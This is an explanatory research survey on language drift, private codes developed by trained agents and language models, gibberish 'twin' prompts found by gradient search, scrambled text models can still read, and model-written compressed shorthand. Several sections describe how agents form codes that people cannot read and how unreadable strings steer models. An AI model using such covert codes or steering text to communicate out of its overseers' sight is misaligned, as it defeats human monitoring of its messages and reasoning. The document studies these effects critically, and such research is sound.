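The agents in those experiments started with no language at all. Agents that first learn English start out using words much as English does, but they make mistakes, and training on reward will correct a mistake with any word their partner can learn to interpret. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several ways of training a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. They tested each speaker with the listener network it had trained with and with human listeners. Random guessing would be right half the time. The results on the harder pairs of scenes were as follows.

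| How the speaker learned | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for leaving the original language | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reward only for choosing among captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

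The pair trained without human language communicated best with each other, but people could only guess at what its messages meant. Training with reward also made the caption-trained speaker better at communicating with its partner and worse at communicating with people. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift that cause such gaps.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping", repeating the last word many times. The log probability of each message under a separate language model measures this drift. It averaged −8.63 for plain captions and −442 for this speaker.

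In semantic drift, words change meaning, though the sentence may stay grammatical. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. The team measured this drift by using a model to estimate how likely the message was given the picture, and by counting the words the message shared with human captions.

In pragmatic drift, the listener learns to infer something from a message that a person would not. This can happen even when every sentence is fluent and true. To isolate this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose only from captions people had written for the target scene, then let training change more and more of the speaker and listener networks.

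| What the reward could change | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one. The team suggests that the agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or even the brightness of the image. The listener could have guessed correctly, since there were only two scenes. The growing gap between how well the listener and people understood the speaker is better evidence of a private code. Perplexity would not reveal this kind of code, because the sentences are ordinary English.

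### Remedies and what they cost

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied drift in a translation game. One network translated French into English, another translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The team scored the intermediate English with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

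| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with rewards for likely English and for matching an image | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the German reward alone, the English deteriorated while the German improved. In one run, the French-to-English network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 examples where a human translator had written "child". No training text used "punk" to mean "child", so the networks must have developed this usage together. The English-to-German network translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German about a child sitting on a rock.

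That network also turned a French sentence about an old man looking at a table into a line that ended by repeating "table". Lee and colleagues explain that the network had no incentive to end its message, so it tended to send the same token repeatedly, and they had to cap the length. The extra "table"s were therefore probably padding, whereas "punk" had a consistent meaning for the reader.

Rewarding likely English restored much of the grammar but did not ensure that the words kept their meaning, so the team added a model that scored how well each message matched a photograph of the scene. This grounding also improved the German translations, but it requires suitable images, which many tasks lack. Freezing the French-to-English network would have prevented drift completely, but the German score would have been 5.5 points lower than with both rewards.

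Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, combined practice between agents with training on human examples. The examples rule out codes that contradict them, and the task reward rules out codes that fail at the task. Agents needed fewer examples to learn the target language when they saw them all before practising together than when they invented their own code first. In a small test, agents that had learned some of the words from examples went on to use other words sensibly while practising together.

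Agents trained on human examples still have some freedom in how they communicate. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents from different random starting points, each with 10,000 examples. When the researchers swapped partners, success varied, and agents did slightly better with the partner they had trained with.

*Seeded iterated learning.* Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Their method begins with an agent that has learned human language, called the student, and repeats the following steps:

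1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher briefly with its partner for reward, so that it gets better at the task and drifts a little.
3. Have the teacher produce messages for many examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's partner adapt to the student, which then becomes the source of the next teacher.

Two results support the idea that limited imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than isolated oddities. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a simpler game, the student's language got worse when the student imitated the teacher's full probabilities for too long, which let it copy the oddities too.

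Lu and colleagues tested the method on the same translation game but trained on the reward in a different way. Plain reward training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

With human data mixed in at a low weight, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift. Compared with seeded iterated learning, they produced English that was up to 1.2 points better but German that was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse.

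The new method has limits too. When the team stopped the cycle and continued with reward alone, the English quickly got worse while the task score kept rising. The agents also still produced odd text for rare words. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that training with human data mixed in can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning makes the model worse at predicting human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

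The speaker in the last row of the table chooses among captions from a frozen model, which prevents most drift because the reward cannot change how the speaker writes. This speaker did best with people but succeeded with its partner 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together. The method also needs the frozen model to produce at least one suitable caption, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect this requirement to be a problem with more general language models.

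### When the agents are language models

Large language models can develop a code without any change to their weights, because they can use earlier rounds of a game as examples. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play a signalling game for 200 rounds. The game used eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender used two or three letters to tell the receiver which one was the target. Both agents then saw the right answer. All agents could see the last 20 rounds, and some could also keep private notes of up to 150 words.

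Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With 25 possible messages, agents with notes averaged 86.7% over the last 50 rounds and agents without notes averaged 74.7%. With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, both groups reached only 54.2%. If two objects got the same message early on, at least one of the eight messages was left unused. To separate the objects, both agents had to find an unused message and agree on what it meant. They rarely did, so the two objects usually kept the same message.

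The notes made some of the codes easy to read. One sender wrote that A meant red, B small, C blue, D circle and E square. Its partner kept a list of whole messages instead, and the pair still succeeded 88% of the time. Two agents can therefore use a code successfully without representing it the same way. Some senders reused an old message for a new object, which made their partner's notes wrong and lowered the score. Talebirad and colleagues call this convention drift. Most settings had only one to three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

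A code between two copies of one model might depend on their shared training. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) therefore paired two different models, GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. After batches of rounds, another model rewrote each agent's instructions using only that agent's record of the game. The agents shared only the messages and whether each round had succeeded.

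In one game, the sender described four-letter strings with twelve symbols from a two-letter alphabet. Each letter in the string could have its own block of three symbols, so "zjvx" became "ggm mgm gmm mmm", sent without the spaces. The receiver chose among eight candidates and picked the right one 90.6% of the time for strings that had not appeared in training. Guessing would score 12.5%, but a receiver could do better without knowing what any block meant, because repeated letters produce repeated blocks, which rule out many candidates. The team simulated this strategy, and it scored 58.9%, well below the agents' result.

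The other game had three-letter strings with six possible letters, and only eight symbols per message. Separate blocks would need nine symbols, but the agents could treat the string as a number. In the code that successful pairs found, the letters x, z, j, k, q and b stand for the digits 0 to 5 in base 6. The string "kbq" is then

3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

which is 10001110 in binary. With "w" for 1 and "p" for 0, the message is "wpppwwwp". A person would see only a jumble of two letters, but it carries an exact quantity, and changing any letter changes the number.

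The agents rarely found this code unaided. In the original set-up, the best accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 5.6% for a receiver that did not know the code. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 96.8%. The receiver could decode the messages but had too few examples to work out the rule. Its memory of 19 rounds held about one successful example on average, and even three would identify the exact rule only 69% of the time, even if the receiver already knew what kind of code it was.

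The team then penalised the sender for using the same message for two strings, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and trained the sender before the receiver. With these changes, some pairs developed a working number code, but others still failed. In four of the seven attempts with the penalty, the sender settled on a base-6 rule.

The successful codes appeared in plain text in the agents' rewritten instructions, so the researchers could read them directly. The small networks' codes, by contrast, exist only in their weights and have to be inferred from how the agents use them. By default, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the instructions for both agents, so the agents may have agreed partly because it tended to suggest the same code to each.

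*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes language models that take images as well as text as input and play a similar game with pictures such as flags. When the researchers asked the models to invent a language for the task, some of the results were more efficient than ordinary language. Models with similar designs and training could also independently develop covert codes that outside observers struggled to interpret. The study shows that models can create such codes on request, but not how often they would do so unasked.

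## Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Unreadable text can steer a model even if it was never trained to use a private code. Without changing a trained model's weights, researchers can search for a scrambled string that affects the model much as a plain request does. The model does not write these strings, but they show how much it can extract from text that people cannot understand.

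### What the search looks for

Melamed and colleagues started from ordinary requests such as "Describe the star formation process." They had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 replies to each request, and then looked for another string that made those replies about as likely. The KL divergence compares the log probabilities of the replies after the two prompts. Those after the readable prompt are fixed, so the search only has to find the string p that maximises the others, summed over the replies d₁ to dₙ:

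Σᵢ ln P(dᵢ | p)

Nothing in this objective rewards grammar, real words or any resemblance to the original prompt.

For the request about stars, the search found the twin "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. For comparison, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply is e^4.4, or about 80, times less likely after the twin than after the original. For GPT-4's question, the factor is about 12 million. In a 100-token reply, each token is on average about 4% less likely after the twin and 15% less likely after GPT-4's question.

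This does not show that Vicuna understands the twin better than English, because the search optimized the divergence directly, while GPT-4 only guessed. The measure also counts every difference in how replies open, and a reply to "What leads to" may open differently from a reply to "Describe".

Many twins are also easier to understand than they look. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", where "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", leaves out the number. The twin of a request for a car-sharing data model contains the phrase "data model for a driver on a car".

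### How the search works

Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. Melamed and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, a method from research on attacks against models' safety training. It repeats four steps:

1. For each position in the prompt, use the model's gradients to estimate which other tokens would make the replies more likely.
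2. Make a set of candidates, each with one token swapped for one of these.
3. Run the model on every candidate and compute how likely the replies actually become.
4. Keep the best candidate and start again.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an input. Swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimates are rough and the third step has to check them.

When the search began with arbitrary tokens, its results were about as good as GPT-4's guesses, but when it began with GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess for about 92 of 100 prompts. The best twins therefore started as readable English that the search partly overwrote.

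The team also tried to keep the prompts readable. Penalising unlikely text made them more fluent but a worse match for the originals. Removing about 15,000 tokens absent from a body of English text left the match about as good as before, so the foreign letters and symbols are not essential.

A search with no preference for readable text will usually end in gibberish if many prompts work almost equally well. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) examines this using models that predict strings of zeros and ones, a case small enough to compute the divergence of every possible prompt up to a given length. Many prompts come very close to the best one, and allowing longer prompts adds more of them. With a limit of five symbols, a search based on samples mostly found the true best prompt. With higher limits, it strayed further from the best prompt, and the proportion of ones in its choices varied so much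 that they were hard to interpret. The details of a twin prompt may likewise be partly accidental, even when its overall effect is real.

### Twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each reply answered the original request. Gemini Pro earned the top rating for 75 prompts, Vicuna-7B itself for 71, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. If the twins relied on a quirk of Vicuna, they should have worked best on Vicuna. The other models more likely recognised words left over from GPT-4's readable guesses, which were the starting point for all these searches. A low rating doesn't prove that a model couldn't read a prompt, because a reply asking what the user meant would also rate poorly.

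A second test avoided this problem by starting its searches from arbitrary tokens. It used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Twins found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. Models trained alike evidently respond to some of the same odd strings, though this is little evidence about models with different training.

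### Sentences that models can reconstruct

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, wanted strings that preserve a statement, so that a model could answer questions about it. Their search looks for the string x from which several models can best reconstruct the original sentence S:

maximise Σ_M Σ_t ln P_M(S | x, t)

Here M runs over the models and t over reconstruction tasks, such as translating the string into natural language. The search begins by shuffling the words of S and inserting exclamation marks. In each round, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B both generate versions with one token changed, and the version with the highest total score across both models goes into the next round. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the search passes candidates between them as plain text.

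The scrambled version of "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." includes "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly", followed by "seastar", "starfish", "arms", 5 and 14 among fragments of code and German. When asked to translate such strings into natural language, models recovered the exact original for 56% of the strings in one test set and 66% in another.

The first set had 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. The second had 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The team scrambled only the information needed to answer the questions and left the questions themselves in plain English. As a control, they used the shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search started from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

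| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: searched | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
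| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The five models not used in the search averaged 80% on the searched facts and 54% on the searched maths. Duan and colleagues express these results as 82.0% and 61.6% of the accuracy on the original text. NUS Computing's *When Gibberish Isn't Garbage* (2025), a feature from the university where several of them work, mistakenly gives 61.6% as the maths accuracy itself.

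Shuffled words alone brought these models to 54% on the factual questions. Answering a question such as "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?" may require little more than spotting the company's name. The maths results are better evidence, because solving those problems requires matching each number to the right thing. The search's strings look noisier than shuffled words but scored twice as high on maths, so the search must have restored some of the relations that shuffling destroyed.

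The team also compared the searched strings with text that kept only the most influential tokens of the original. With 70% of the tokens kept, four models scored 12% to 25% on the maths, compared with 41% to 75% for the searched strings. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the shortened starfish problem, for example, has lost the number 14 and can't be solved without it.

Duan and colleagues also report much worse results when they excluded the original words from the search, so their strings are more like word puzzles than a private code. Models can solve some of them without being trained as chatbots. Given eight worked examples in normal English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the scrambled problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals.

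### How models might read the scrambled text

Duan and colleagues propose that models pick out the key words and then work out how they belong together. To test the first part, they deleted one token at a time and measured how much this changed Llama-3-8B's final vector, from which it predicts the next token. Tokens that also occurred in the original sentence usually had more effect than other tokens. This supports the idea that the model largely ignores the noise.

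The evidence that the model rebuilds the original word order is weaker. One problem states that Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice that many the year before. With the noise removed, its scrambled version reads "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". A question about how many geckos Brandon sold the year before supplies much of the missing structure. The team found that the model's vectors for the scrambled and original text became more alike as it read such a question. But the same question followed both texts, which would probably make the vectors for any two texts more alike.

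Converting vectors from the middle of the network into words gave "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice" for the gecko example, followed by more repetitions. That is closer to the original order but still far from a sentence. For a statement about Ruiz's monthly salary, the result mostly kept the scrambled order. The model may not need to rebuild the sentence if it can link each number to the right thing while answering.

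### Learning from scrambled instructions

The team then tested whether models could learn from such text, using LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. GPT-4 shortened the instructions because the search could not handle long ones. The team scrambled the shortened instructions and left the answers in plain language. They trained three base models on this set, and others on the readable short instructions, random tokens or no instructions.

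GPT-4o compared replies from each model trained on scrambled instructions with those from its counterpart trained on readable ones. The table below gives the resulting win rates, corrected for length, and average scores on MixEval, a mixture of question sets.

| Base model | Win rate of scrambled against readable | Readable | Scrambled | None | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.78% | 55.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
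| Gemma-2-9B | 47.13% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.22% | 76.0 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

The win rates average 49.71%, where 50% would be a tie. (Duan and colleagues also report an average of 48.82% elsewhere in the paper.) Part of this success comes from the answers, which were the same readable text in every version, so even models trained with random instructions learned something from them. The fair measure is therefore the improvement over random instructions. For Llama-3-70B, scrambled instructions raised the MixEval score by 12.1 points over random tokens and readable ones raised it by 13.3, so the scrambled text kept nearly everything that made the instructions useful for training.

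Training on such strings also makes models better at reading them. After training on scrambled maths problems, four models averaged 31.8% on new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. So the strings have regularities that a model can learn. But training on scrambled problems did not work as well as ordinary training, although it had with LIMA. The team suspects that the maths problems are too long and complex for the search to preserve fully.

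### Inside the network

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found that odd prompts and ordinary ones produced very different activity inside two small models of the OPT family. This suggests that the models were not simply recovering ordinary language from the odd prompts. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. A person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the answer. For the larger model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, a search found that "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" worked better.

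Across the tasks, this model reached 46.1% accuracy with such prompts, compared with 28.8% with human-written ones. Their perplexity was about 30,300, compared with 400 for the human-written prompts. However, the search had learned from up to 1,000 examples of each kind of fact, so a prompt could also raise the score by favouring common answers. "Antarctica" is itself a possible answer to the question about continents.

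Kervadec and colleagues then compared which of the network's units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations in any layer. Units typical of human prompts responded most to ordinary words such as "why" and "really". In the smaller model, units typical of machine-made prompts often responded to programming terms, but this result is tentative because only four units in each model qualified as typical of machine-made prompts.

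These findings need not conflict with those of Duan and colleagues, who used larger, newer models and strings that kept most of the words of a sentence. Kervadec and colleagues used five-token prompts that only had to produce the right answer. In their study, the overlap between human and machine-made prompts also tended to be higher in the larger of the two models.

In a control experiment, the same search on untrained networks produced prompts with 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. Odd prompts work by using what a model has learned from text, so a search cannot find prompts that get the right answers from just any network.

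### Which tokens carry the effect

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed machine-made prompts token by token. Their main set had 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt made the model produce exactly the same continuation as the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence did. For instance, a string that contains "throne" and "Somerset" and ends in "where" makes the model continue with "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London."

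The researchers first deleted whatever tokens they could without changing the continuation. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and roughly a fifth of all tokens could be deleted. The search has to fill a fixed number of places, so some tokens probably only make up the length. Numbers, punctuation and bits of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained.

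The last token was almost always necessary. Most neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occur together in the model's training text, but the last token and the first word of the continuation occur together about as often as neighbouring words in normal text. For example, "where" is an ordinary word before "he was arrested", even if the words before "where" are strange.

The team then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had no more than 15, but the average was 303 because some tokens had a great many. These were fillers, meaning that some token had to be in that position but it hardly mattered which. Key words had few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

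Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto", for example, changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This suggests that the parts of a prompt contribute their own meanings, but the tendency was modest. When only one word of the continuation changed, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

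The order of the tokens matters, so the prompts are more than lists of key words. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a measure of text overlap, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. The scores may be low partly because shuffling breaks up words that consist of several tokens.

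Melamed and colleagues had tested whether only a few key words in a prompt matter and reached a different result. They replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word. Almost every token made some difference, and the replacements generally disturbed twin prompts more than readable ones. Their test used KL divergence, which registers any shift in the probabilities, whereas the other test looked for an unchanged continuation, which shows only that the model's first choices stayed the same. A token can therefore be unnecessary for the most likely reply and still affect how likely the alternatives are. The marker may also disturb a model more than a common word would.

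Models respond to ordinary text in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The last token was again decisive, and the others again included both key words and fillers. Unreadable prompts seem to work because of how models process all text, including good English.

### The supposed vocabulary of DALL-E 2

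In these experiments, a search program produced the unreadable text. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making images from captions, produced gibberish itself, often drawing it where a picture called for writing. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) suggested that this gibberish belonged to DALL-E 2's own vocabulary.

In 2022, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used strings from the resulting image as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that the farmers might be discussing birds that were interfering with the vegetables. A similar request about two whales and food led to a string that produced pictures of seafood. Combining strings sometimes worked, and one combination produced images of birds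 eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis themselves reported that the string for bugs worked in about half the images, and that the one for birds sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for another style. Some copied strings produced random images, and finding reliable ones took much trial and error. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* points out that DALL-E 2 could not reply that a prompt was unclear, so it drew something for any input. Anyone who tries enough strings will therefore find some whose pictures seem to fit, so this selection weakens the evidence considerably.

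The research analyst Benjamin Hilton repeated the request about whales. According to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language*, the text in the new image was "Evve waeles", which Hilton took for nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He thought Daras had been lucky with the original string. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that Hilton concluded nobody had yet found a secret language in DALL-E. But he did get birds from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" every time, so this string needed an explanation.

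In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) found a likely reason why some made-up words produce pictures of birds. The tokeniser splits words into fragments, and these made-up words begin with some of the same fragments as Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families. The model had probably seen those names in captions for pictures of birds, so the fragments could be enough to suggest a bird.

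If fragments can carry meaning in this way, new words built from them should work too. Millière combined parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. It drew butterflies for "farpapmaripterling", which he built from four words for butterfly. DALL-E mini, a different program with a different tokeniser and training data, drew mushrooms for the same word. These examples support the explanation, although Millière presents it only as a possible and perhaps partial cause of the original result.

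A few strings had fairly stable effects, which derived mostly from human words. A language would also need, among other things, words that keep their meanings in new combinations and a system that uses them consistently in its own output. Daras and Dimakis found only occasional signs of either. Millière therefore thinks "hidden vocabulary" may be a misleading name for what they found.

### Irrelevant prompts that change scores

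Some prompts affect a model's results even though they are unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about topics such as tone, rituals and characters, and filtered out any that contained words related to the task. They tested the rest on sample questions, had the model vary the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the final prompt on questions not used in the search.

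With Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for a method that tailors prompts to the task. With three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best alternatives. Some of Qwen3.5-27B's gain may come from the form of its answers, since the irrelevant prompts all told it to answer the question directly. Under the general-purpose prompts, it got only 47% to 83% of the GSM8K problems right, while a much smaller model reached 90% with an irrelevant prompt, so the larger model was probably losing marks for reasons other than arithmetic.

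Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish made up mostly of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they searched separately for prompts that raised accuracy and prompts that made the model choose option A.

| Model | Correct: best general prompt | Correct: irrelevant | Correct: gibberish | Option A: direct command | Option A: irrelevant | Option A: gibberish |
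|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% | 51.1% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Gibberish raised the largest model's accuracy from 41.1% to 55.2%, as much as readable irrelevant prompts did. This rise doesn't establish that the string contained a hidden instruction to think carefully. It could also have come from a change in the form or length of the answers, which the English remnants in the string could have caused on their own. Testing the same remnants with different gibberish would show whether the gibberish tokens matter.

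Gibberish prompts were worse than readable ones at making most models choose option A. But with the smallest model, gibberish worked better than the direct command, so Batorski and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such a specific effect needs a coherent text. The comparison also favours the readable prompts, because the researchers asked for prompts about coming first, which hint at the first option.

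A twin prompt must have a much more specific effect than raising a score. The twin about stars makes replies about star formation likely, which a general change in the model's style or effort could not do. Swapping twins would test this. If the twin about soil made the replies about stars just as likely, neither twin would carry its topic.

Prompts vary in how well they work on other tasks and models. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B reached 90% accuracy with the irrelevant prompt found for that task, but only 14% with one found for medical questions, perhaps because the medical prompt asked for the wrong form of answer. With the same GSM8K prompt, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 38%, compared with 53% for a prompt found for that model, while Llama-3.2-1B scored within about two points of its result with its own prompt. The strings of Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the facts it needed even though it wasn't used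 in the search, most likely because they still contained so many of the original words.

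## Shorthand that models write, and which other models can read it

Search programs wrote the scrambled prompts that steer models much as ordinary requests do. Models can also write compressed text themselves, and which other models can use it depends on what they have in common with the writer. When researchers ask for the densest possible text, models mix languages, symbols and emoji, and most other capable models can use the result immediately. But a model's lists of random-looking numbers can change the behaviour of a closely related model that trains on them, while having little or no effect on most other models.

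### A legal judgment in BabelTele

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked chat models to compress long documents for other models to read. They call the result BabelTele. Their standard instructions tell the writer that its audience is another, equally intelligent language model. The instructions ask it to choose the densest word from any human language, replace conjunctions and long sentences with emoji, mathematical symbols or punctuation, make the result clear to any model without a codebook, and keep every detail. The writing models had no special training and did not see the questions that the reading models would later answer.

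One example compresses a Chinese appeal judgment about a flat whose buyer had not received an ownership certificate. One line, on compensation for the delay, begins with "LateCert: K silent=>SPC商品房§18.2", followed by a calculation of the amount. The whole line breaks down as follows.

| Fragment | Meaning | Source of the convention |
|---|---|---|
| LateCert | The certificate is overdue | Clipped English |
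| K silent | The contract has no rule for this | "K" for "contract" in American legal notes |
| => | Therefore | Logic and programming |
| SPC商品房§18.2 | Article 18(2) of the Supreme People's Court's rules on housing sales | English initials, the Chinese term for commercial housing, the section sign |
| Base 368636*4.75%BankRate | Interest at the bank rate of 4.75% on the price of 368,636 yuan | Arithmetic |
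| Cap 3y pre-suit | For at most three years before the lawsuit | Clipped English |
| =>52531 | The buyer gets 52,531 yuan | Logic and programming |

The sum is right, since 368,636 × 0.0475 × 3 is about 52,531. Elsewhere, π stands for the buyer who sued and Δ for the defendants, as in American law students' notes. A house emoji appears once next to the flat's address and then replaces it. "K" means a contract, but "120k" is an amount of money, and the reader can distinguish them only by context.

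A lawyer who knows Chinese and English could work out most of this, so it is closer to shorthand than to a cipher. The header also seems to contain a mistake, because it describes the document as the appeal judgment but gives the case number of the first court's judgment.

### How much of the content survives

The best-known result is that BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. Zhu and colleagues measure meaning by how accurately a model answers questions from the shortened text, relative to its accuracy with the original. They give both figures in their abstract without linking them to a particular experiment. The result is probably close to the best case, because 99.5% is also the highest score in their comparison of writers and readers.

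The shorthand is statistically unlike ordinary English. Across eight models, its perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the original passages, while the perplexity of plain English summaries stayed within 18% of the originals. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 9.6 on the original passages and 176.6 on the shorthand.

Good compression should raise perplexity, because each remaining token has to carry more information. A perplexity of 9.6 corresponds to 3.3 bits per token, and 176.6 to 7.5 bits, 2.3 times as many. A text cut to 27.9% of its length would need 3.6 times as many bits per token to preserve everything, including the exact wording. BabelTele falls short of this, but most questions about a document don't depend on its exact wording. Some of the extra perplexity may come from odd spellings and symbols that add no information.

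In a small test, university students read ten passages, either in full or in BabelTele, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. They did worse with BabelTele and rated it harder, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the BabelTele versions, remained accurate. The test had only 30 questions, so each one changes a score by more than three percentage points, and Zhu and colleagues do not state how many students took part. The result suggests that people struggle with such text at first sight, but practice or a short key might help them a lot.

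A readable summary can do nearly as well as BabelTele. In a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8% of questions correctly with the original text, 62.5% with BabelTele and 61.1% with summaries. BabelTele and the summaries used about the same number of tokens. In larger tests on stories and council meetings, BabelTele's advantage over summaries grew as the texts got shorter.

### Which model reads which model's text

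If BabelTele were a private code, a model would read its own text better than other models do. Zhu and colleagues tested six models as both writers and readers, using 214 questions from QuALITY, a set of long passages with four-option questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reader | Original text | DeepSeek's text | Gemini's text | GPT-5.4's text | Claude's text | Qwen's text | Kimi's text |
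|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94 | 79 | 83 | 90 | 90 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemini | 97 | 88 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 77 |
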